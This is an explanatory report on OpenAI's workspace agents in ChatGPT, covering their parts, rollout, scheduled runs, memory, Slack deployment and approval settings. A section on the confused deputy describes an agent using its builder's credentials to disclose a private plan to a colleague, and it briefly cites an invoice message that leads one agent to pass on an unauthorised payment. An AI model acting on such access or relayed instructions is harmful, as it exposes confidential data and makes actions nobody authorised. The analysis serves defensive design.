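# Workspace agents in ChatGPT: OpenAI's shared agents for teams, launched in April 2026

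## What OpenAI launched in April 2026

Workspace agents are AI agents that members of an organisation share inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A team sets one up for a recurring job, such as writing a weekly report or sorting customer complaints. The agent does the job using the organisation's files and software, when someone asks or on a schedule. A workspace is the managed ChatGPT account of a company, university or school, with its members, roles, settings and connected software.

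OpenAI announced the agents on 22 April 2026, in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*. It offered them as a research preview, an early release for customers to try, on four plans: Business, Enterprise, Edu (for educational institutions) and Teachers (a free plan for staff of American schools). They were not available on personal subscriptions. The preview was free, and OpenAI planned to start charging on 6 May but later moved the date to 6 July. OpenAI described the agents as an evolution of custom GPTs, the configurable versions of ChatGPT it introduced in 2023, and promised an easy way to convert custom GPTs into workspace agents.

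OpenAI's announcement gave six examples from its own teams. A software reviewer checks employees' requests for new software against the company's approved tools and policies, and files IT tickets. A feedback router monitors Slack, support channels and public forums and turns complaints into prioritised tickets. A metrics reporter pulls data every Friday and writes a report with charts. A lead outreach agent researches and scores potential customers and drafts emails to them. A vendor risk agent checks suppliers for risks such as sanctions exposure or weak finances. OpenAI's accountants use another agent to prepare journal entries, reconciliations and variance analysis for the month-end close. These descriptions are OpenAI's own, and it gave no error rates for any of the six agents.

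### From a chatbot to an agent

A chatbot answers a question with text, and the person who asked has to do whatever comes next. Gulezian (2026) shows how an agent differs in *Understanding Workspace Agents in K-12 education*, an article on OpenAI's training site. A school principal can ask ordinary ChatGPT to draft the agenda for one staff meeting. An agent could do this every week by gathering items from shared documents, summarising what people agreed to do last time, sorting the updates by owner and preparing a draft for the principal to review. Gulezian breaks such an agent down into a trigger that starts the work, a process to follow, the tools and files it may use, and guardrails that determine when it should pause or ask a person. Gulezian recommends ordinary ChatGPT for one-off writing help or open-ended brainstorming.

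A fairly simple loop lets a language model work through many steps, as OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A program around the model puts together a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool request.

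In the example of the principal's agenda, the model might first request a search of the shared folder. With the list of files in its prompt, it might request last week's notes, then this week's submissions, and then write the draft. The model can use the earlier results at each pass, so it can change its plan if a file is missing or empty. The prompt also gets longer with each pass. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the text exceeds a set threshold, the program replaces it with a shorter version that represents the work so far.

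To open a folder or send an email, the model only produces a request, which the program around it carries out. This makes it possible to control an agent, because the program can check permission settings or require human approval before acting.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents*, a guide for people who build these agents, contrasts them with traditional automation. Traditional automation is often deterministic, meaning that it follows the same predefined steps each time until someone changes the logic. An agent is more probabilistic, because a model interprets the situation and makes limited decisions about how to proceed. This is useful when the inputs are messy, as customer complaints are. It also means that one successful test is weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a fixed script.

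### What Codex is

Codex is the program around the model. Bolin uses the name for a suite of software agents that includes a command-line tool, a cloud service and an extension for the code editor VS Code. They all run on the same core loop. OpenAI first aimed Codex at programmers. For workspace agents, Codex supplies the cloud environment, where each agent has a place for its files, code, tools and memory and can keep working while the user is away.

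Some coverage of the launch wrongly described Codex as a language model. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces workspace agents in ChatGPT to automate team tasks*, for instance, attributed the agents to "OpenAI's Codex model". The language model is separate from the Codex loop, which can run with different models. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI also uses "Codex" in the names of some models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, for which Bolin mentions an instruction file.

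### The parts of an agent

Building an agent takes no programming. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder describes the job in ordinary language, reviews a draft plan and has ChatGPT turn the plan into an agent. The builder can then adjust its parts, try it on a sample request and publish it. Templates are also available for areas such as finance, sales and marketing.

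An agent's core parts are its instructions, which describe its job, and the model that follows them. Builders can also set the model's reasoning effort, which is roughly how much computation it uses to work through a problem before responding.

Agents get most of their access through apps, which OpenAI has also called connectors. An app links ChatGPT to an outside program such as Google Drive, Google Calendar, Slack or SharePoint, so that the agent can read data or make changes there. A builder can choose only from apps the organisation has enabled, and decides for each one whose account the agent uses and which actions need approval. Agents can also use web search and image generation.

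Where no ready-made app exists, a builder can connect other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. A program that follows the standard, called an MCP server, offers the agent a list of tools with a description of each and the inputs it needs. Bolin's example is a small weather server. It offers the model a tool for fetching a forecast, which takes a latitude and a longitude, and the model can request it like any other tool. A company might do the same with its in-house stock database. In the command-line version of Codex, which Bolin describes, however, the protective sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

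A skill is a reusable package of instructions and files that describes how to carry out a particular process. An accounting agent might need an app to access the ledger and a skill to follow the company's procedure for reconciling it, because without the skill the model would have to improvise a procedure. Builders can write a new skill, upload one or choose from those already available to them.

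Files are reference material that the builder attaches, such as a policy document or a scoring sheet for sales leads. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists limits of 512 MB per file and 10 GB per agent, and warns that very large collections may prevent an agent from running. Memory is what the agent retains from earlier runs. OpenAI advertised it as a reason why agents improve as teams use them, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), a document for Enterprise and Edu customers, says that an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and shares nothing between them. If one colleague corrects the agent in ChatGPT, the correction presumably does nothing for the next colleague until someone with editing rights changes the instructions.

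Agents receive work through channels. Every agent has a ChatGPT channel, where people open it from the sidebar or type @ and its name in a conversation. The builder can keep the agent private, share it with colleagues by link or list it in the organisation's directory. A second channel is Slack, the workplace messaging service, where an agent can respond to every message or only when someone mentions it. By June OpenAI had added a third, an interface through which other software can start a run. At first, the calling program got an acknowledgement but could not retrieve the agent's response through the interface. By November it could get a link to the resulting conversation and check the run's status.

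The remaining part is the schedule, which starts the agent automatically at set intervals. Builders can also go back to an earlier version of an agent, duplicate it for a different task, and see how many runs it has had and how many people have used it. Joint editing came after the launch, and by November an owner could let colleagues or whole groups edit the same agent.

### From preview to general release

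OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced a gradual rollout over the weeks following 22 April, with agents off by default until an administrator enabled them. OpenAI's *Understanding Workspace Agents in Higher Education* gives the same default for universities. For Business customers, which tend to be smaller organisations, agents were on by default at launch, according to OpenAI's separate release notes for that plan, *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

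Enterprise workspaces with Enterprise Key Management (EKM) could not use agents at launch. EKM gives organisations control over the encryption of the data they store with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, one key encrypts the data, and a master key held by the customer encrypts that key. OpenAI has to ask the customer's key system to unlock the first key before it can read anything, so a customer can in principle shut OpenAI out by withdrawing permission. OpenAI added support for agents in EKM workspaces on 7 May, while agents were still in preview. This is slightly odd, because its overview of EKM excludes features that are not yet generally available.

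General availability followed two weeks later for Business, Enterprise and Edu, probably on 21 May. OpenAI's release notes for Enterprise and Edu have the same notice under both 21 May and 22 May, but the Business notes have it only under 21 May. With this release, builders could set safeguards on the actions an agent may take in each app, and administrators on all three plans could view agents' activity and usage in their console.

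On 28 May OpenAI let builders choose an agent's model and reasoning effort, and added GPT-5.5 as a model option. The same update let agents produce audio files and respond to relevant follow-up messages in a Slack thread without being mentioned again. ChatGPT also began asking builders setup questions. Enterprise and Edu administrators, but not Business administrators, got a setting that controls which roles may publish agents to the shared directory.

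### What happened to the Teachers plan

The Teachers plan is missing from the notice of general availability, although it was one of the four plans listed in April. The Decoder's news report on the launch, *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, lists the same four, so Teachers was not added to the original list by mistake in a later edit. OpenAI was also promoting the agents to schools at the time. Gulezian's article, published the day after the announcement, suggested uses from substitute teachers' packets to handbook updates. But the release notes of 22 April mention a rollout only to Business and Enterprise workspaces, so it is unclear how many Teachers workspaces received the feature.

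OpenAI's descriptions of this plan stop mentioning workspace agents after May. In June, OpenAI listed custom GPTs and shared workspaces among the plan's features. In August, it introduced plugins for schoolteachers, which are installable bundles of skills and connected apps, in *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026). By late November, the feature list in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers* included plugins and ChatGPT Work, a newer product for longer tasks, but still not workspace agents.

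On 2 December 2026 OpenAI's product page, *Scale your team with workspace agents*, still offered the agents as a research preview on all four plans, including Teachers. That contradicts the company's notice of general availability from six months earlier, probably because nobody had updated the page. OpenAI does not appear to have announced or explained a withdrawal from the Teachers plan. Feature lists can be incomplete, so some Teachers workspaces may still have agents. More probably, agents on that plan never got past the preview, and OpenAI now expects teachers to use ChatGPT Work and plugins for the same jobs.

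## A weekly metrics agent: how a run works in the cloud

OpenAI's metrics reporter, which produces a report with charts every Friday, is a good example because its job involves most of what workspace agents can do. The April announcement described it in one sentence, but *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes in detail how to build a similar agent. That agent checks a salesperson's calendar, researches the customers they are about to meet and writes a brief for each meeting. A team would build and schedule a metrics agent in the same way.

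### From a description to a published agent

The builder starts by describing the job, which takes three short paragraphs in the sales walkthrough. Most of the description covers details that a new colleague would have to ask about. On Fridays, the agent should prepare briefs for Monday's meetings. It should skip events with no outside guests and look for company news only from the last 30 days. Each brief should be two to three pages long and go in the team's SharePoint folder.

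A metrics agent needs similar detail. A team might ask for sign-ups, revenue and cancellations from a particular spreadsheet for the seven days ending Thursday night, with a chart comparing each figure with the previous eight weeks. If the description is just "this week's numbers", the model could include Friday morning or leave it out.

OpenAI's *Workspace Agents for Faculty-Staff Follow-Along Resource Guide* (2026) advises builders to decide beforehand what document or decision the agent should produce and which approved systems it should draw on. In a one-page handout, OpenAI also tells builders to define when the agent should start and when it should stop or ask for help. A sensible rule for the metrics agent would be to stop if the spreadsheet has no rows for Thursday. Without such a rule, the model might write a fluent report based on only six days of data.

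ChatGPT turns the description into a draft plan, which the builder can correct before selecting "Build this agent". Builders can also skip this stage and fill in the parts themselves. In a demonstration during OpenAI's recorded webinar *Build Hour*, ChatGPT stayed in a pane on the left while it filled in the agent's apps, instructions and skill on the right. If the job needs an app that nobody has set up, ChatGPT guides the builder through connecting it.

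The builder still has to check the result, because instructions do not give an agent access to anything. An agent instructed to save its report in SharePoint cannot do so until someone adds the SharePoint app and enables the action for creating files. If the organisation only allows agents to read from SharePoint, OpenAI suggests having the agent return its document in ChatGPT instead.

The builder then tests the unpublished agent in Preview, which runs it on a sample request and shows each step, including which files the agent opens and how it uses its skill. The agent's actions in Preview are real, and OpenAI tells builders to check after a test that the expected files exist, that the email arrived and that its links open for the recipient. It would be wise to point a new metrics agent at a private folder first, so that the whole team doesn't receive the test reports.

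OpenAI also suggests testing the sales agent on a past meeting and comparing its brief with one that a person wrote. This test suits a metrics agent even better, because an analyst has probably already reported on earlier weeks, and the agent's totals should match those reports exactly.

When the builder is satisfied, selecting "Create" publishes the agent.

### The Friday run

To schedule the agent, a user opens the published version, chooses the ChatGPT channel and sets the days and time. The sales walkthrough uses weekdays at 4 p.m. Eastern. The user can also add instructions for the scheduled runs, such as which period to cover.

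According to OpenAI, a scheduled run runs as the person who created the schedule, so an app that relies on each user's own account will use that person's account. OpenAI does not explain in the walkthrough or in its help article what happens to the schedule if that person leaves the organisation, so a team that depends on the Friday report should probably find out in advance.

At the set time, Codex starts the loop of model responses and tool requests that Bolin describes. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils workspace agents, a successor to custom GPTs for enterprises* describes the Friday report as effectively a Codex cloud session that runs code to fetch and transform the data, renders the charts, writes the text and saves what it learned for the following week. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits OpenAI's own account of the product.

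The run might go as follows. The model requests the spreadsheet through its app, and Codex fetches it. The model then writes a short program that selects the right seven days and adds up the columns. Codex runs the program and returns the totals to the model. For the charts, the model writes code that produces image files. Finally, the model uses the totals to write the summary and requests the actions that save the report and email a link to the team.

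The code matters because language models can make mistakes when they do arithmetic directly in text. A program adds up 50,000 rows as reliably as five. But it can still add up the wrong column without producing an error message, so comparing the agent's totals with an earlier report is a useful test.

Working with files also saves space in the model's context window. OpenAI says developers building their own agents with its Responses API had to work out where to put intermediate files and how to avoid pasting large tables into a prompt. It gave them an isolated computing environment with its own file system, where the model proposes commands and the platform runs them. If the metrics agent works the same way, the full table of transactions can stay on disk, and only the column names, a few sample rows and the results need to go into the context window.

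The last step is the most likely to hold up an unattended run, because by default an agent asks for approval before it changes anything in an outside app, and there may be nobody at the screen on a Friday afternoon. OpenAI tells builders to check the first scheduled run for approvals and failed actions before relying on the email. The recipients also need permission to open the folder where the report is saved, which they may not have even if the agent does.

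Afterwards, the builder can open a page listing the agent's earlier runs and view each one's trace, as the Build Hour showed. If someone notices an odd revenue figure on Monday, the trace should show which file the agent read and what it did with the contents.

### What is known about the cloud environment

OpenAI has published little about the computing environment where the agents run. The index of its developer documentation for workspace agents lists two pages, one on starting runs from other software and one on the access tokens this requires. In these pages, the help article and the security overview, OpenAI does not specify how much processing power or disk space a run gets, which software is installed, whether the model's code can reach the internet or how long a run may last. It is also unclear whether a failed scheduled run restarts automatically.

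OpenAI's documentation for Codex as a coding product is much more specific. *Agent approvals & security* explains that coding tasks in Codex cloud run in containers, which are isolated environments on OpenAI's servers with their own files and programs. During the setup phase, the container can use the network to install software. During the agent phase that follows, when the model carries out the task, the container is offline unless the customer has enabled internet access. Passwords and keys that the customer configured for the environment are available during setup, but Codex removes them before the agent phase begins.

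OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the reasons for this default. A web page might contain hostile instructions, or code running in the container might send secrets to an outsider or download malicious software. In September OpenAI introduced shared cloud environments for Enterprise customers' coding work and said each task gets its own isolated workspace.

Workspace agents run on Codex, so they may well follow the same rules, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Even an offline container would not necessarily stop the metrics agent from reading Google Drive, because the program around the model can handle app requests and web searches outside the container. The restriction would mainly affect code the model writes, such as a script that downloads exchange rates from a central bank's website. That script might fail, and the only way to find out is to try it in Preview.

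It is clearer what an agent can use again the following Friday, with one important exception.

| Material | Available at the next run? | Who benefits from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, skills and attached files | Yes, as they stand in the published version | Everyone who runs the agent |
| Memory from ChatGPT runs | Yes, if the builder has enabled memory | One user |
| Memory from Slack runs | Yes, if the builder has enabled memory | Everyone in one channel |
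| A report saved in an outside app | Yes, if the agent can read that location | Anyone with access to the location |
| Working files, such as a cleaned table | OpenAI does not specify | Unknown |

Because of the last row, a builder should not rely on anything left over from the previous run. If this week's report needs last week's cleaned figures, the safe approach is to have the agent save them in a spreadsheet next to the report and read them from there.

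Attached files are a poor place for weekly data because they presumably stay the same until someone replaces them. They work better for information that changes slowly, such as the company's definition of an active customer. The size limits leave plenty of room for such information, but OpenAI recommends attaching only what the agent needs and splitting large documents, because performance may decline as the collection grows.

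### Memory, and whether agents improve with use

ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents* quotes OpenAI's claim that agents "get better as teams use them", because they have memory and people can correct them in conversation. It adds that everyone gets any improvement immediately, since the agents are shared. This is only partly true, because of how memory works.

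An agent's memory is a folder that persists between runs, where the agent can save notes, drafts and outputs. An OpenAI engineer said in the Build Hour that the agent can save things either when a user asks or on its own. In the sales walkthrough, a user might tell the agent which recurring meetings to skip. The agent saves a note that later runs can use, but the underlying model does not change. Each agent has a separate folder for each ChatGPT user and each Slack channel.

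Suppose Ana created the schedule for the Friday report. Her colleague Ben opens the agent in ChatGPT, sees that it counts refunded orders as revenue and tells it to subtract refunds. The agent saves the correction in Ben's folder, and Ben gets the right figure the next time he asks for revenue. But the Friday report runs as Ana, so it presumably uses Ana's folder, which lacks the correction. The whole team, including Ben, would then receive a report that still counts refunded orders as revenue. Ana and Ben can also get different revenue figures from the same agent on the same day, and neither has an obvious way to see why.

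OpenAI does not state outright which folder a scheduled run uses. It does say that the run takes place as the schedule's creator and that each user's ChatGPT memory is separate, which implies that the run uses the creator's folder.

The claim is more accurate in Slack. If Ben corrects the agent in the finance channel, the note goes into a folder that the agent uses for everyone in that channel, so his colleagues there benefit without doing anything. The correction doesn't reach the same agent in the sales channel or the Friday run in ChatGPT. But if Ben is wrong about refunds, his mistake may affect everyone else in the finance channel.

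A correction meant for every user has to go into the agent's instructions, a skill or an attached file. ITPro's description is accurate for these changes. A team's agent will therefore improve if somebody collects the corrections and writes them into it. OpenAI has not described any way to copy a useful note from one user's memory to the whole agent.

Finding the corrections also takes some work. Users can view their own memories on the agent's page. In May, OpenAI began letting Enterprise and Edu workspace owners view each agent's memory files in the admin console. But a builder who is not a workspace owner would probably have to ask colleagues what they have told the agent.

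Keeping the folders apart helps protect confidential information, though it weakens the sales pitch. A finance director might use the metrics agent to look at figures for an unannounced acquisition. If all users shared one memory, a note from that conversation could turn up in a junior colleague's report.

### Changing an agent that people already use

Ana can fix the refund problem without interrupting the Friday report. She can rewrite and preview the instructions in a draft, while users and schedules stay on the published version until an editor selects "Update". If the new version turns out to be worse, she can publish an earlier one again. This presumably restores the agent's configuration but doesn't change its memory folders, so a mistaken note may remain there.

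Colleagues with "Can edit" permission can also change the draft and publish new versions. A lower level, "Can chat", lets people use the agent and view its instructions and tools, so the instructions are not a good place for anything confidential. Only the owner can delete the agent, give others editing rights, change who in the workspace can find it, or set up its channels. If a person has access both individually and through a group, OpenAI applies the higher of the two levels.

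All editors of an agent work on one draft, and unlike Google Docs, ChatGPT does not merge changes that they make at the same time. If Ana and Ben are both editing and Ben saves first, Ana sees a save conflict message and has to refresh to continue, which replaces her version with his. OpenAI advises people to copy unsaved work before refreshing and to coordinate larger changes. Sharing one draft also means that if Ana leaves a half-finished change overnight, it will probably go out when Ben publishes a small fix the next morning.

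Colleagues with permission to build agents can duplicate this one if they want something different. The regional sales team could make a copy that reports only on its region. The copy is a separate agent, so someone will probably have to repeat Ana's correction about refunds in it.

Builders could also edit agents from Codex, at least for a while. In the October 2026 version of its help article, OpenAI described a beta plugin that let users ask Codex to find an agent, rewrite its instructions, add an app as read-only or schedule the agent for Mondays at 9 a.m. Codex published the changes only when the user explicitly asked it to. The plugin could upload new files but not replace existing ones, and it could not change who had access to an agent.

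The plugin could not preview or run an agent either, so people still had to open ChatGPT to test their changes. Workspace agents run on Codex, but the plugin used Codex only to edit an agent's settings. The November version of the help article no longer mentions the plugin. OpenAI may have withdrawn it or moved the instructions elsewhere.

### Starting the report from other software

A metrics agent on a fixed schedule can run before its data is ready. If the company's sales data usually finishes loading at 3 p.m. on Friday but is two hours late one week, an agent scheduled for 4 p.m. will report on incomplete data. It would be better for the system that loads the data to start the agent when loading finishes, which it can do through the interface for outside software. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) lists weekly reporting among the interface's uses.

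The builder adds an API channel to the agent and publishes the agent. The outside program then sends a message to the agent's address at OpenAI, with text such as "The data for the week ending 4 December is ready," and identifies itself with an access token. OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens* explains that an administrator must first allow members to create these tokens. Each token belongs to one person, and the request fails if that person lacks permission to run the agent.

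OpenAI's server returns the code "202 Accepted", a standard web response meaning that it has accepted the request but not necessarily finished processing it. At first the program received nothing else, and OpenAI's October help article still described the interface this way. OpenAI later added a status check, which its *Trigger workspace agent runs* describes as a test feature. The program receives a run number and can use it to check whether the run is waiting to start, in progress, suspended (waiting for an outside action or tool), completed or failed.

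The program still cannot retrieve the agent's answer. The agent has to deliver the report somewhere, such as a folder or a Slack channel, and the program or a person has to look for it there. OpenAI recommends including a unique reference in each request and having the agent repeat it at the top of its output, so that the report is easy to find. This is a good precaution even with the newer status check. In OpenAI's sample instructions, an agent that cannot reach its destination should say so in its response, so a run might well count as completed although nobody has received a report.

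A request can carry two optional labels. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the loading program can resend the request with the same "idempotency key". If the first request got through, OpenAI's server will return the original result without starting a second run, so the team does not get two reports. The other label, a "conversation key", lets separate requests continue the same conversation, which would suit a correction to Friday's data that arrives on Monday.

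OpenAI does not say which memory folder these runs use, since the security overview covers only ChatGPT and Slack. The runs appear as ChatGPT conversations, so they may use the memory of the person who owns the access token. Until OpenAI clarifies this, a team should put anything the report depends on in the agent's instructions, including the rule about refunds.

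## A product feedback agent in Slack: whose account it uses

A scheduled metrics report runs under one person's account, but an agent in Slack takes requests from everyone in a channel, so it matters whose account it uses when it opens a file or creates a ticket. One example is OpenAI's feedback router, which turns complaints into tickets. In a mock-up OpenAI published with its announcement, a colleague asks the agent, named Sola, for the latest feedback on a mobile app, and it replies in Slack with a summary.

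### Setting up the agent in Slack

According to OpenAI's *Deploy ChatGPT workspace agents to Slack*, an administrator first has to enable one app in ChatGPT, install another in Slack and let all Slack members manage user groups. A user group is normally a list of people who can be notified with a single mention, such as @designers. Workspace agents use user groups for their handles, the names people type to call them. An organisation that lets only administrators manage groups therefore has to relax that rule.

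The builder then connects the agent to Slack, picks a handle that no other group there uses and chooses a channel for the agent to work in. For a private channel, someone must also add the ChatGPT Agents app in the channel's settings, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* explains.

The builder also chooses whether the agent will "Only reply when @mentioned" or "Respond to all relevant messages". OpenAI elsewhere describes the second setting as responding to every message. From its label, the setting appears to let the agent judge which messages are relevant, but OpenAI does not explain how. It suits a channel for complaints, because people there don't need to remember the agent's handle. In a general channel, waiting for mentions would be safer.

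Since OpenAI's update of 28 May, people don't have to mention the agent again when they reply in a thread. If it asks which version of the app a customer has, a colleague can just answer "the Android one". Builders can still set the agent to respond only when mentioned.

### From a message to a ticket

OpenAI has not published the router's instructions, but its guide for builders outlines a similar agent. The agent starts when someone submits a form in Slack. It reviews the feedback, groups related items, summarises the main themes and suggests who should follow up. It then drafts tickets, which it may submit only after approval.

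Suppose a support worker reports that three customers lost their drafts after the latest update. The agent might search the ticketing system for the same fault and find nothing. It would then draft a ticket with the three reports, a priority and a suggested owner. Once someone approves the ticket, the agent would submit it and post a link in the Slack thread.

OpenAI demonstrated such a run in its Build Hour, using the software reviewer and invented company data. An engineer asked in Slack for Screen Studio, a screen-recording program. The agent checked the request against a list of approved software and found a suitable alternative, but that program had no licences available, so the agent created a task for the IT department in Jira, a ticketing program, and explained its reasoning in Slack. The engineer showed the answer from an earlier run of the same request because the agent takes longer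 to reply than a chatbot.

Slack can identify the person who typed the request. But Jira and Google Drive have their own accounts and permissions, so the agent needs a way to sign in to them.

### Two ways to sign in

For each app, the person building the agent chooses between an end-user account and an agent-owned account. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in to the app as themselves. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one shared connection for everyone, and nobody has to sign in during a run. Some versions of the building interface show this choice as a switch labelled "Use for everyone".

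The agent in OpenAI's sales walkthrough uses both kinds of account. Each salesperson needs their own meetings and email, so the agent reaches Google Calendar and Gmail through end-user accounts. It reaches SharePoint through an agent-owned account because the whole team works from the same customer documents. OpenAI runs this agent in ChatGPT so that people can use their own calendars and email, since every app would need a shared connection in Slack.

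OpenAI says Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who calls the agent. To connect Google Drive, a person normally opens a Google page, chooses an account and agrees to the access. ChatGPT can show this request and wait for a response. A workspace agent in Slack can't, so its connection has to exist before anyone sends a message. The limit probably comes from how OpenAI built workspace agents, because its later @ChatGPT app for Slack can ask people to authorise their own apps, according to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*.

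A builder who wants to use an existing agent in Slack must therefore replace any end-user connections. Sharing the builder's own account can cause problems, but it is often the quickest option, since setting up a separate account may require help from the IT department.

### A file that only the builder may open

Maya, a product manager, builds a feedback agent and connects her own Google Drive as the agent-owned account so the agent can read customer interviews. Her Drive also contains an unshared plan to close the mobile team. She publishes the agent to a Slack channel of 40 people, and one of them, Tom, asks it what is planned for the mobile team next year.

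The model requests a search of Drive, and the app sends the search to Google with Maya's credentials. Google confirms that Maya may open the plan and returns its contents. Nothing checks whether Tom may open it. The model can then summarise the plan, quote it or copy the text into a new file, and everyone in the channel can read the reply. If the agent posts only a link to the original, Tom won't be able to open it, because Google will check his own account.

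The reply appears in Slack under the agent's handle, but in Drive the agent acts as Maya. Google's records would presumably show that Maya opened the file. If Maya has also enabled editing, Tom could ask the agent to change a document, and the change would appear under Maya's name. With a shared Gmail connection, he could ask it to send an email from her address. The default approval step applies to these edits and emails but not to reading files, so it does not prevent the agent from disclosing the plan.

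Tom might come across the plan without snooping or even knowing it exists. If he asks why customers complain about the mobile app, the search might return the plan because it discusses those complaints. If the agent responds to all relevant messages, Tom might not even need to address it. The agent could also save a note about the plan in the channel's memory, and the note might remain there after Maya disconnects her Drive.

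Maya could instruct the agent never to discuss staffing. This would probably help, but the model has to interpret the instruction and may not recognise every file it covers. OpenAI's Slack article says people can search only the messages and files they already have access to in Slack, but that limit applies to material stored in Slack, and Maya's plan is in Drive.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person instructing it and uses that authority on the person's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

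Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records. One customer, who did not have permission to write to the billing file, named it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

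In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but could not specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references to files that also carry permission to use them. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had one.

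Unlike the compiler, which had the customer's authority available, Maya's agent has no connection to Tom's Drive account, so it cannot check which files he may open. The model could still refuse to show Tom the plan, but the refusal would be based on a guess about whether he should see it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for the problem. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or agent and a resource it may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

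(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

Here the user is Tom and the resource is Maya's plan. The paper's example is an employee who cannot access the personnel database but asks the agent for all salaries and gets them because the agent has access.

Google cannot easily detect the problem, because it receives a valid credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices. One of the messages contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance. The payment service can verify the credential but cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment.

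Maya can't rely much on a test, because the agent's decisions depend partly on how people word their requests. Even if the agent refuses when she asks about the plan, Tom could get its contents a week later by wording the question differently.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI mainly recommends using a service account, which a company creates for a particular job rather than for an employee. Maya's company could create one for the feedback agent and share only the folder of customer interviews with it. The agent could then no longer open Maya's private files, and its edits would appear under the service account's name. Jira would presumably also show that account as the author of every ticket, so Maya should have the agent include the name of the person who reported the problem.

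OpenAI's help article tells builders in one place to use a service account "when possible" and says in another to always use one. ChatGPT also accepts personal accounts, although administrators can decide who may publish agents with agent-owned connections.

A service account can still be a confused deputy, meaning that people can use its access to reach things they couldn't open themselves. In the sales walkthrough, OpenAI warns that anyone who can run the agent can use its enabled SharePoint actions through the service account. If Maya's service account can open a folder that only 10 of the 40 people in the channel are allowed to read, the other 30 can get the folder's contents from the agent. The account should have access only to material that everyone in the channel is allowed to see. OpenAI does not describe any automatic check for this, so Maya would have to compare the permissions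 herself, and do so again when someone joins the channel or adds files to the folder.

OpenAI also recommends least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its job requires. Maya can limit what the account can open and turn off actions the agent doesn't need, such as deleting or sharing files. She can also add an action constraint, a rule that restricts how the agent may use an app, for example by letting it read only one Google document. She describes the restriction in ordinary language, and ChatGPT turns it into a rule for her to review.

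Constraints limit what the agent can request, but they do not filter what an app returns. OpenAI's example is a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A permitted search could still return an email containing that word. Listing the documents the agent may open is safer than listing the words it may not search for. Hardy rejected a similar fix for the compiler. Tymshare could have blocked the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files.

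If a builder uses a personal account anyway, OpenAI suggests limiting the agent to a trusted Slack channel that contains only company employees. This keeps out contractors and customers, but it would not have protected Maya's plan from Tom, who is an employee. The later @ChatGPT app does not respond to Slack guests, but OpenAI doesn't say whether workspace agents ignore them too. A personal account is much less risky in a private channel as long as Maya remains the only member.

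If Maya makes a mistake, her colleagues may not be able to correct it. While an agent is active in Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps, even if others have permission to edit the agent. A co-editor who notices that the agent is using Maya's Drive can rewrite its instructions, but Maya or an administrator would have to deal with the connection.

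## A sales outreach agent: when it must ask for approval

Maya's feedback agent could cause trouble just by reading a file. An agent that deals with customers can also do harm by acting, since nobody can take back an email to a customer. OpenAI's main safeguard is to have the agent ask a person for approval before it acts.

OpenAI's lead outreach agent works on inbound leads, people who have contacted a company about buying something. It researches and scores them, drafts emails to them, and updates the customer relationship management (CRM) system, where the company records its dealings with customers. OpenAI's own sales team uses a similar agent that puts its drafts directly in the salesperson's inbox.

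### Which steps read and which write

Suppose Lena, a clinic manager, asks a software company called Acme about prices through its website form. Priya, a salesperson at Acme, runs the outreach agent on the enquiry. By default, the agent needs approval only for write actions, which are actions that change something outside ChatGPT.

| Step | Type | Approval by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Lena and her clinic in the CRM | Read | No |
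| Search the web for the clinic | Read | No |
| Score the lead | Neither | No |
| Compose the email in ChatGPT | Neither | No |
| Save the email as a draft in Priya's Gmail | Probably write | Probably yes |
| Send the email to Lena | Write | Yes |
| Record the score and the contact in the CRM | Write | Yes |

OpenAI does not say outright whether saving a draft is a write action, but a draft does change the contents of the Gmail account.

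The score may matter more than anything else in the table, and nobody has to approve it. If the agent misreads the clinic's size and gives Lena a low score, it may never propose an email to her for Priya to approve. Priya would notice the mistake only if she looked through the low-scoring leads herself.

### The approval settings

The default for write actions is "Always ask". Depending on the app, builders can also choose "Never ask" or a custom setting for particular write actions. With a custom setting, Acme's builder could let the agent save drafts freely but require approval before it sends anything.

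By mid-November 2026, at least one user had complained online that custom per-action approvals were missing from workspace agents. OpenAI's help article still described them that month, but said they depend on the app. The user may have chosen an app that doesn't support them, or there may have been a fault.

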